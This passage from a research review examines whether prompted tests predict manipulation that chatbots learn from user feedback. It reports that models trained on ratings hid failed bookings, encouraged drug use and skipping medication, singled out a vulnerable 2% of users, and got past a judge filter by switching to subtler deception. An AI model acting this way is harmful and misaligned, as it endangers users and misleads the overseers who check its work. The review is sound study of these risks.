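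The team developed this division on five environments, then tested it on the sixth, Inbox, after registering its predictions. The predictions held, and framing had about six times the effect of difficulty. This is a good test, but six environments is a small sample, and a statistical check that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.106, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Some of the classification is also debatable, since stating a false valuation in Bargaining looks a lot like distorting a fact.

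In Village, six players each receive 20 tokens a round. The tokens they contribute to a pool are multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the difficulty level, and shared equally. A player who contributes one token therefore gets back between 0.2 and 0.3 of a token, so keeping it earns more that round at every level. Difficulty may have had so little effect in Village because it hardly changes the incentive to keep tokens.

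Zaman and colleagues ranked models in each environment by how much they manipulated under the permissive framing, then correlated the rankings between environments. A correlation of 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order in both environments, and −1 would mean the reverse order. The average correlation over the ten pairs formed by the first five environments was 0.055. Four pairs had negative correlations, and none exceeded 0.55. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

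Each of these correlations is very noisy because it is based on only six models. If the rankings were unrelated, single correlations would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the average of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The result therefore rules out a strong common order but not a weak one.

The environments also measure different things. Debate measures efficacy, or how far jurors, who are also language models, change their minds. Village measures selfishness, and a player can keep its tokens without misleading anyone. Committee uses the model's private ratings from before it has tried to influence anyone. In one of the published Bargaining transcripts, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 negotiate, and one admits to the other that its true valuation is lower than the numbers under discussion. The other proposes that both state 80 and split the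 tokens evenly. The first agrees, and the scorer records a lie, although it deceived neither party. A better set of measures might well have produced more agreement between tasks.

Even so, these results count against ranking models with a single prompted benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four highest scorers in CogManip, kept 99.7% of its tokens in Village under the permissive framing but gave misleading or false answers only 19% of the time in Sales. If the order of models changes between two prompted tasks, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same between prompting and training, which differ more. A prompted test would be more likely to predict the effects of training if its task matched the training, for example if a test of companion chatbots were used to predict how training on user ratings would change a companion chatbot.

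The paper calls two of the models it tests GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its list of API names gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It is unclear which versions the team ran, and this also limits the comparison between models.

### Stating a reward in the prompt

Zaman and colleagues also varied the incentives stated in the prompt. In Sales, for example, the prompt said either that nobody tracked the model's performance or that it would earn 10 or 100 points per sale. This made almost no difference. They conclude that a line such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric" in a product's system prompt does nothing unless the actual reward or the structure of the task changes too.

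If this is right, a tester can't imitate training on thumbs-up ratings by telling a model that its goal is to get them. A model that ignored that prompt could still learn to manipulate users when trained on the ratings, so prompted tests of this type would underestimate learned manipulation.

The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion, however. Incentives mattered in Committee, and the paper's discussion section groups that task with Bargaining as a case of "binding" incentives, but its overview of the prompts classes Committee's incentive as purely verbal. In Inbox, the stated incentive affected Gemini about as much as the framing did (0.203 against 0.210) and affected Grok 4 slightly more (0.187 against 0.166). The paper also contrasts the effects of binding and verbal incentives across tasks, despite warning that their sizes can't be compared that way.

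Even the Bargaining penalty was text in a prompt, which specified how much the model would lose by overstating. At the highest setting, lying could never benefit the model. The five models that reason before answering nearly stopped lying at that point, while Llama 3.3 70B, which does not, barely changed. So the models that could work out the consequences acted on them. The experiment compares a vague description of a reward with a precise one, without changing any model's weights. Only training can show whether training on user satisfaction has more effect than describing it in a prompt.

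### High scores and obedience

All three studies leave open how much of a high score comes from the chatbot simply being good at following instructions, including harmful ones. HumaneBench's results suggest that this may be a factor, since the models became more humane under the good persona and mostly harmful under the bad one. Rumage similarly notes that the models' skill at following instructions also makes them easy to steer.

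In some tasks, the instruction redefines the behaviour as acceptable. The permissive prompt in Bargaining calls a false valuation "a legitimate negotiation tactic", which makes overstating a valuation closer to bluffing at poker than to deceiving a customer. The response can also be blatant. When Gemini was allowed to favour its candidate in Committee, it gave that candidate 20 out of 20 on every criterion and comparable candidates 0. Someone trying to rig a committee would be subtler, so this looks more like a model acting out the part of a biased judge.

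The bad persona is similarly theatrical. When researchers asked how Gemini 3 would answer a user who wondered whether it had feelings, it wrote "With you, it's different", described a rush of anticipation, and asked whether the user felt a spark too. Many films and novels contain seductive machines that talk like this, so a model would naturally associate such talk with an order to exploit people. Thumbs-up ratings may favour much duller behaviour, such as agreeing with a bad plan or leaving out a warning, in which case the instruction would have produced a vivid example of the wrong behaviour.

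The wording of a particular prompt probably does not fully explain the effect of framing. Zaman and colleagues rewrote their framings twice for Bargaining and Sales, once formally and once conversationally, and the effect stayed within 20% of its original size. But the reworded prompts still gave the model an order, so the check does not show whether the model was following instructions or was already disposed to act that way. A more useful comparison varies how much the prompt specifies, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they gave a model a covert goal with and without a list of tactics.

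### Low scores and refusal

A low manipulation score on these tests may only show that the model recognizes a harmful instruction. Safety training teaches models to refuse requests that look harmful, and an instruction to disregard human well-being looks harmful. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether the model would learn to manipulate users if it were trained on their feedback.

In Inbox, the model sorts a manager's email under a system prompt that discourages messages on one topic, such as billing complaints. The milder of two prompts describes these messages as a waste of the manager's time and asks the model to handle them "quietly when you can". The permissive prompt explicitly allows the model to archive or hide them. GPT-5.5 suppressed these messages slightly more often than other messages under the mild prompt (by 5.7 percentage points) and not at all under the permissive one.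 For four of the other models, the gap grew steadily as the prompts became more permissive, reaching 72 percentage points for Llama.

The GPT-5.5 result comes from only 36 runs per prompt, and nearly all the effect came from one of the three incentive levels, so it could be noise. Still, it shows how a test could mislead, since a tester who used only the explicit prompt would have found no problem with GPT-5.5.

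Committee gives stronger evidence that blunt and mild prompts can rank models differently. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how strongly they responded to framing, once over all five levels, including the extreme prompts, and once over just the three milder levels in the middle. The two rankings were almost exactly reversed (a correlation of −0.943). They broadly agreed in Bargaining, Village and Sales, so the reversal isn't a general rule, but a tester can't know in advance which kind of task they have.

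User feedback resembles a blunt order even less than the mild prompts do. A thumbs up contains no stated aim, so it doesn't trigger a safeguard that responds to suspicious instructions.

Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost nothing in Inbox under any prompt, including the mild one, which did not explicitly ask it to hide messages. This is better evidence of a stable habit of serving the user, at least in that task, than a low score under an explicit request alone. In Bargaining, however, the same model overstated its valuation in 11.9% of cases. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, and Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did.

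### What a model can do and how firmly its safeguards hold

Prompted tests can be useful even if they don't reveal what a model is disposed to do. Building Humane Technology separates a model's "humane defaults" from its "steerability", and steerability matters because some operators do write prompts that tell models to disregard users' interests. The finding that one instruction turned 10 of 15 models harmful is important to a company choosing a model for a companion app. The effect on the user is the same whether the model is obeying the instruction or playing a role.

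Prompted tests also show what a model can do. If DeepSeek-V3.2 can make a simulated user feel guilty when given a target to meet, reward training wouldn't have to teach it that skill. But the effect of training also depends on how often the model gives the harmful reply without being instructed to, which a prompted rate does not measure. Two models could be equally manipulative under the bad persona, while one manipulates a hundred times as often as the other without it.

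The uninstructed runs may therefore be more useful than the instructed ones for predicting learned manipulation. HumaneBench has a baseline condition and the task-dependence study has a condition with no framing, but CogManip gives every model a target. But as the 2% example showed, a good baseline would have to report separately on users who are likely to reward harm. It would also need to report how often specific harmful replies occur, as well as a mean score.

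It is less clear what firm safeguards predict about training on user feedback. GPT-5's safeguards held under the bad persona. The model might also change more slowly when trained on gameable ratings if its safety training gave it a general tendency to look after users, but not if it mainly learned to spot bad requests. Resistance to mild prompts may be the better predictor, because it depends less on recognizing a request as harmful. None of the three studies trained a model, so their scores cannot settle either point.

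## Experiments with human participants

A language model played the user in all the prompted benchmarks, so they don't show whether a real person would have changed their mind. Two large studies used real people. Google DeepMind compared a prompt that names manipulative tactics with one that only gives the model a goal. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities compared prompts with a reward, measuring how far each moved people's opinions. The second study comes closer to testing whether prompting predicts the results of training.

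### The DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) presented the findings for DeepMind as evidence about the misuse of AI. The team therefore wasn't studying the effects of training on user feedback, but its results bear on them.

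Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then talked to Gemini under the tactic prompt, and another third under the goal prompt, which also told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read flip cards instead. The cards also favoured one side, so comparing these groups with the card readers shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

In the policy task, people considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleep tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The researchers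 had made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

The two measures of belief were "flipping" and "strengthening". Participants who started on the opposite side from the model flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or on the model's side strengthened their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end.

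### More than three times the cues, little more effect

An LLM judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of Gemini's responses on public policy under the tactic prompt and in 8.8% under the goal prompt. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on an out-group.

If the cues accounted for most of the persuasion, the tactic prompt should have changed many more participants' minds. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's published counts.

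| Outcome | Tactic prompt | Goal prompt | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped view | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped view | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
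| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped view | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The two prompts did not differ significantly on nine of the 12 outcomes, including all four in public policy. They did differ on strengthened views in finance and on both belief measures in health. In health, the goal prompt was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

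A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. The tactic prompt came out ahead on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. For flipped views in public policy, the gap of about 3.6 points has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the tactic prompt may have flipped no additional people or nearly ten more in every hundred. The outcomes within each domain come from the same people, so 12 results in one direction are weaker evidence than they would be from 12 separate experiments. Still, a small advantage for the tactic prompt seems more likely than none. The cues may not be the reason for it, because only the goal prompt banned deception.

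The health results may reflect how knowledgeable Gemini seemed, rather than guilt or fear. Participants rated its knowledge on a five-point scale. In health, it averaged 3.32 under the tactic prompt and 2.78 under the goal prompt. The gap was much smaller in finance (4.21 against 4.06) and almost absent in public policy (4.36 against 4.32). So the tactic prompt helped most where it also made Gemini seem better informed. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions and become less engaging. The tactic prompt may have weakened this effect. Nobody counted cues in the health conversations, so we can't tell from this study which explanation is right.

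The cue rates are also less certain than they look. The judge matched expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set built from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15) than with ordinary annotators (−0.046), but both scores are poor on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A threefold difference between prompts is probably real despite this noise, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

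The study also tested only one model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalization. DeepMind's topics were far milder, so those models might have complied on them. But a model that refused the tactic prompt could have a very low cue rate and still persuade people under the goal prompt.

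### Training would favour the cues that work

Akbulut and colleagues also found that some individual cues correlated positively with belief change and others negatively. A single rate for all cues therefore combines tactics that may help a manipulator with tactics that may put people off.

The correlations don't establish which tactics work, because the team did not randomly assign tactics to participants. Gemini may have used fear or guilt mainly when someone resisted. People who resist are harder to persuade, so a tactic that worked could still show a negative correlation. An ineffective tactic could also show a positive correlation if Gemini used it mostly on people who were already changing their minds.

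Training on outcomes would reinforce the replies that changed minds, whether or not they contained one of the eight cues. Suppose a developer rewarded Gemini with 1 for each flipped view and 0 otherwise, at β = 0.1, and Gemini's only options were to behave as it did under the tactic prompt or as it did under the goal prompt. By the formula for the training optimum, the 3.6-point gap in public policy would multiply the odds of the tactic-prompt behaviour by only about 1.4, and the 14-point gap in health would multiply them by about 4.2. An evaluator who had only the cue rates from public policy would see a large difference between the prompts, and could easily expect training to push towards fear and guilt much more strongly than the outcomes support.

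This calculation uses averages, which could hide a minority on whom guilt works well, as in the 2% example. The published results break participants down by country, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries were significant. In public policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act on their views even though they strengthened those views less often. A model might therefore learn different things from a reward for changed beliefs than from a reward for changed actions.

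Participants also rated how helpful Gemini was, which is the study's closest equivalent to a thumbs up. In public policy, they rated the model almost equally helpful under the tactic prompt (4.24 out of 5) and the goal prompt (4.25), although they found it less balanced under the tactic prompt (3.50 against 3.70). They seem to have noticed the slant without lowering their helpfulness ratings. In health, they rated the tactic-prompted model more helpful (3.16 against 2.71). Training on these ratings would therefore barely discourage the tactics in public policy, and might encourage the tactic-prompted behaviour in health.

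### Simulated participants brought out more manipulation

The DeepMind team also ran the policy conversations with language models as participants, which shows how far simulation inflates the cue rates.

| Share of responses with a cue | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic prompt | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Goal prompt | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Instruction to help the participant decide | not tested | 1.9% |

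Both rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants as with real ones. But the two prompts ranked in the same order, and the ratio between their rates was similar (2.9 simulated, 3.4 real), which is some reassurance for prompted benchmarks that compare conditions.

The simulated participants' prompts suggest why they might behave differently from real ones. Each had one of four personas, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance, and the prompts told all four to take an interest in the arguments and ask questions. A paid participant may just type "ok" and move on. But the higher rates may instead come, at least in part, from the instructions given to the model, since the team was free to prompt it more aggressively than in the human studies when no real person would read the output.

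The four personas differ in how much they know and how readily they accept advice, but none describes the people who matter most when a company trains on user feedback. Those are users with different preferences about what to reward, such as someone who is lonely or who wants to hear that a bad habit is fine.

The simulations include one condition that the human studies lack, in which Gemini was asked only to help the participant reach a decision. In that condition, 1.9% of its responses contained a cue. Giving it a covert goal raised the rate to 22.3%, despite the ban on deception. The 8.8% rate with real people was also measured with a covert goal in the prompt, so it does not estimate the uninstructed rate from which training would start, even though the prompt names no tactics.

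### Prompts and a reward tested on the same people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues; preprint July 2025, published in *Science* December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. A model's effect is the difference in final opinion between the people who talked to it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so participants were not just being polite to the chatbot.

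The team instructed every model to argue for a set position, using one of eight randomly assigned prompts. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can." Others were instructions to use storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, or deep canvassing (drawing out a person's views before arguing). The prompt to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

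The team built a reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

This is best-of-N selection. The paper calls it "post-training", but it doesn't change the persuading model's weights, and the candidates all came from a model that had already been told to persuade. So the study compares prompting alone with prompting plus selection on a reward. It does not include a model that learned to persuade through reinforcement learning.

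Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection with a reward model added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The facts prompt added almost exactly as much to the basic prompt across all the experiments. On commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8, so a sentence asking for facts would have achieved more than the reward model did. The abstract makes post-training look clearly better than prompting, with gains of up to 51% and 27% respectively, but it compares the largest gain from each. The small Llama model improved by about half, from roughly 6 points to 9, and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

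Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies did little for commercial models because the candidates were too similar. If so, this is a weakness of best-of-N as a test of what training would do.

The team did change the weights of the Llama models in one condition, by fine-tuning them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The gain was only 0.26 points, which was not significant. A conversation can succeed because the participant was easy to convince, and imitating the whole conversation doesn't teach a model which replies were persuasive.

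The largest change in persuasiveness came from OpenAI's training, not the researchers'. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and as far as the researchers could tell, the two differed only in post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about that training to show what it rewarded, so the result can't count as a case of learning to persuade from user feedback. But it does show that a developer's general training can change persuasiveness by more than the best prompt did.

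### The reward and the best prompt favoured the same tactic

The team used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its counts with those of professional fact-checkers. The facts prompt, which was the most persuasive prompt, led the March version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Selection on the reward also increased the number of claims, by 1.15 per conversation for the Llama models. The reward model had learned from the earlier conversations what tended to persuade people, without any instruction to prefer facts.

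So a prompted test could have predicted the direction of the reward's effect, but only if the tester had measured how each prompt affected real people. Before the experiment, researchers had theoretical reasons to expect moral appeals and deep canvassing to work too. A tester who picked one of those prompts and measured only how well the model followed it would have had a precise measurement of a tactic the reward was unlikely to favour.

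Both methods also made the models less accurate. Under the facts prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selection reduced accuracy by 2.22 percentage points for the Llama models. These drops are not directly comparable because the models differ. Choosing among 12 replies is also fairly mild pressure, and training that pushed harder for attitude change might reduce accuracy much more.

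False claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. In one condition, the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but the effect on opinions fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. Models most likely make more false claims when they try to include more facts because they start to run out of true ones.

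A reward can therefore make a model less honest even when dishonesty doesn't itself increase the reward. The correlation with reward in the proof by Shapira and colleagues doesn't have to be causal. Here, false claims could become more common because they come with the long lists of claims that do persuade. A prompt to fabricate would not have revealed this, since its results suggest that fabrication doesn't help persuade and that rewarding persuasion would not increase it.

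DeepMind's cue count would also have missed the problem. Its eight cues include false promises and exaggerated dangers, but none covers a made-up statistic about rents or hospital waiting times. An evaluator who wants to know how an outcome reward has changed a model needs to check facts as well as count emotional tactics.

The loss of accuracy was larger when the methods were combined. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, selection and personalization used. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

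### Persuading people and pleasing them

This study measured persuasion, which includes more than manipulation. A participant who changed their mind because of a sound argument counts the same as one who was misled, and 81% of all the claims were accurate. The reward model increased persuasion, but only the loss of accuracy suggests that some of this increase may have come with manipulation, and inaccurate claims can also be honest mistakes.

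The reward was also attitude change, whereas the worry about user feedback concerns approval and retention. These goals can favor opposite behavior, because a model has to argue with people who disagree to change their attitudes, but may get more thumbs up by agreeing with them. A chatbot trained on approval could become more sycophantic and less able to change anyone's mind, in which case its behavior under the facts prompt would be a poor proxy for what it had learned.

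The results on personalization need the same caution. Giving models information about a participant, such as their initial opinion, age and party, increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people respond to political messages in much the same way. A model would likewise gain little by targeting users if they all approved of the same things, but people clearly differ in whether they would give a thumbs up to encouragement to take drugs, and Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to exploit that difference.

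A closer test would start with a model that has no instruction to persuade, select the replies predicted to make users give a thumbs up or come back, and show them to real people. The existing data could already answer the smaller question of whether selecting replies to change people's minds also kept them talking, by comparing the length of conversations with and without selection. Participants were paid after two turns and could stop there, but conversations lasted seven turns on average.

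## Reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users

Williams and colleagues used user approval as the reward, which is much closer to what a chatbot company collects than attitude change is. But their users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how real people would react.

### The training loop

The main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it, enough that none came up twice in training. Each training round had four steps.

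1. The current model talks to simulated users for one or two turns.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations get a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs down. The rest drop out.
4. One pass of training on the labelled conversations updates the model's weights, and the next round starts from the updated model.

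The team ranked conversations because language models were very bad at following an instruction to click a thumb only occasionally. As a side effect of ranking, some conversations earn a thumbs up in every round, however careful they all are. In the first round, the winning replies may be only slightly more indulgent than the others, which would let the model drift towards harm in small steps.

The update in step 4 uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. KTO only needs single replies labelled good or bad. Training on human preferences usually requires two replies to the same message and a judgment of which is better. Chatbot users rarely provide that, because they normally see one reply, which they may rate.

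For each labelled reply, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under a reference model. It compares r with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the new model has drifted from the reference overall. Leaving aside the weights that balance the two kinds of label, training then maximizes these values:

thumbs up: S(β × (r − z))

thumbs down: S(β × (z − r))

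S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, with diminishing returns. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel each further gain less.

With β at 0.1, as in most of these runs, a thumbs-up reply has a value of 0.5 when r equals z. Raising r by 10 makes the reply about 22,000 times as likely and increases its value to 0.73. Raising r by another 10 increases the value only to 0.88. In a 200-word reply, each word's probability has to rise by an average of only 5% to make the whole reply 22,000 times as likely.

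Williams and colleagues argue that manipulation comes from imperfect feedback, so the choice of training method should matter little. In preliminary runs, a variant of expert iteration, which trains the model only to imitate the best conversations, produced similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What the model learned in four settings

The team built four kinds of conversation and trained a separate model on each. The table shows the average simulated rating before and after training for the case where all the users were gameable.

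| Setting | Topics | Turns | What the simulated user rated highly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 1 | Support for a harmful habit or impulse | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 2 | Replies without errors | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8 | 2 | Replies that felt good | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 4 | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | 6.76 | 9.62 |

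Before training, the only notable harm was in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour became more extreme as training went on.

In therapy-talk, users describe a temptation and make clear that they want to give in. The trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from her workplace, the model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid notice. In political-questions, it praised Stalin to a user who had asked whether change sometimes requires violence. The model was already fairly sycophantic about politics before training.

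In booking-assistance, the booking tool always returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The model learned to hide the failure. Sometimes it claimed success, for example by confirming an anniversary dinner at a restaurant whose reservation system was down. Other times it cast doubt on the user's plans or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

Action-advice users are undecided about whether to do something. After the chatbot replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation and so reward the chatbot for persuading them. One simulated transplant patient asked about skipping a day of the drugs that prevent organ rejection. The trained model suggested taking a break and said that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference.

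The settings differ in how much the model had to discover. In therapy-talk, the researchers wrote in the rating prompt that a gameable user tempted to overspend wants the chatbot to affirm that decision. The reward for harm was therefore in the rater's instructions, and the model only had to find out what the rater wanted. The action-advice rating prompt describes an emotional user who rates by feeling, and it does not mention harmful choices. The action-advice result is better evidence that training can find manipulation that nobody described, although the researchers had decided in advance that the harmful choice would turn out pleasant.

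Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. The action-advice model also lied about bookings, with an average rating of 7.68 on that task, compared with 2.91 for the untrained model. The therapy-talk model scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the model trained on them. Training on political questions barely changed ratings elsewhere. Testing a model outside its training task can therefore catch some learned behaviour, but it is hard to predict which tasks will reveal it.

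### The system prompts stayed the same

The chatbot had the same system prompts before and after training. It was instructed to help its patient in therapy-talk, to guide users towards positive thinking and problem-solving in action-advice, and simply to be a helpful assistant for political questions. The untrained model mostly behaved well under these prompts, so the prompts alone can't account for the harm.

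Booking-assistance is a less clear case. The prompt that Williams and colleagues reproduce makes a great user experience the chatbot's primary goal and states that users will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. That is close to a goal prompt with a hint about concealment. But training taught the model to break the prompt's rule against giving ticket details without a successful search, a warning that the tool's message often repeats after an error.

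Neither the main text nor the appendices report a condition in which the untrained model is instructed to win high ratings or keep users engaged. Such a condition would directly test whether prompted behavior predicts trained behavior, because the model, conversations and simulated users would be the same as in the training experiments. It would also take little work or compute, since the code is public and the model is small. If the instructed model flattered all users but still admitted that bookings had failed, prompting would have predicted the trained model's sycophancy but not its lying.

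### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a population of only gameable users is unrealistic for therapy, because many people value a difficult truth over approval of a bad habit. They therefore trained more therapy-talk models on mixed populations, in which gameable users still rewarded encouragement of the habit and the other users rewarded advice against it.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart by notes placed before the user's first message and labelled as its memory of earlier conversations. The notes gave the user's name, age, job, history and character traits. Claude wrote traits implying that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

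Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently from other users. The researchers gave it two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. His history and message were identical in both. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him to shout at his staff and family more often.

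The average ratings show how far the targeting went.

| Therapy-talk model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| After training, all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| After training, 2% gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only on gameable users treated everyone as if they wanted encouragement, and the other users rated it very low. The model trained on the mixed population got higher ratings from both groups than the untrained model did. But its rating from gameable users rose only about half as much as that of the model trained only on them, possibly because the team evaluated the version with the highest average rating during training. That average depends almost entirely on the non-gameable users, who make up 98% of the mixed population.

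A developer tracking user satisfaction would have seen nothing wrong. The average rating across all users rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, and roughly nine-tenths of that gain came from users who wanted good advice and rated the model's advice more highly after training. Training improved the model for these users but harmed the remaining 2%.

### Changing what marks a gameable user

Reviewers and others suggested changing the marker because the word "gullible" might itself have encouraged manipulation. The researchers ran four more versions of therapy-talk, each with half the users gameable.

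In one version, the notes described gameable users as liking red and the others as liking blue. A gameable user might have a lucky red armband, and another user a blue stress ball. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the "gullible" notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make the model more careful at first, so it tries fewer harmful replies. If they are right, describing users as gullible slowed the learning, and the model needed only a cue that correlated with the reward.

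The other versions had no notes. Where the opening messages differed fairly clearly, the model again learned quickly. Where the differences were subtle, it struggled in one-turn conversations and did better with a second turn. In the last version, both groups sent identical openings, so the model could learn who was gameable only from the user's next reply. It still learned to encourage harm but often misjudged users. In the versions with subtle differences or none, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of the others. (An earlier draft of the paper gave those figures only for identical openings.)

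These versions show that the model doesn't need a label, but they don't show that it could find a 2% minority from subtle clues. The published ratings allow a rough estimate of how much harder that would be. Always encouraging the user gained about 4.3 points from gameable users and lost about 5.4 from others, so a harmful reply raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable. To reach that likelihood, a clue must be about 1.25 times as common among gameable users as among others when half of users are gameable, and about 60 times as common when 2% are. If a model still gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of others in the 2% population, about 93% of those replies would go to users who disliked them, and training would make most of them less likely.

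The 2% result therefore depends on a strong clue. Real products may well provide one, because some chatbots keep memories of their users and others can read months of past messages. Williams and colleagues note that users could even train a chatbot, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only when it sees their own profile. They compare this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave harmfully. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but ordinary optimization created this one.

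### Mixing in safety data and filtering with a judge

The team tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The simpler one was to mix examples from two standard safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's SafeRLHF, into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. This may be because the two sources of data rarely conflicted. A model can refuse the kind of request found in a safety dataset and still encourage a dependent user to gamble.

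The other approach used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations, removing them from the training data before each update. The researchers tried a generic prompt, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a low threshold. They also tried keeping the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and attempts to combine the versions' advantages didn't work.

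Filtering the training data with a judge failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline replies that the judge considered harmless. Even with the worst examples removed, the more indulgent of the remaining replies presumably still earned better ratings, so each round of training made the model more indulgent. One model trained this way agreed with a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job.

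In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge often missed the problem, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see errors and that hiding an error was an example of deception. With this filter in place, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether subtitles would be tiring. After the search failed, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the failed search.

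Williams and colleagues regard this as harder to detect than lying, which users would probably discover when they turned up without a ticket. However, the setting may have contributed to this behavior, because the error message in some of these conversations included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. Steering the user towards other plans follows the wording of that instruction, while a false confirmation clearly violates it. The result still shows that a filter can change the form of deception without removing it, but a model with different error messages might have learned another way to avoid being flagged by the judge.

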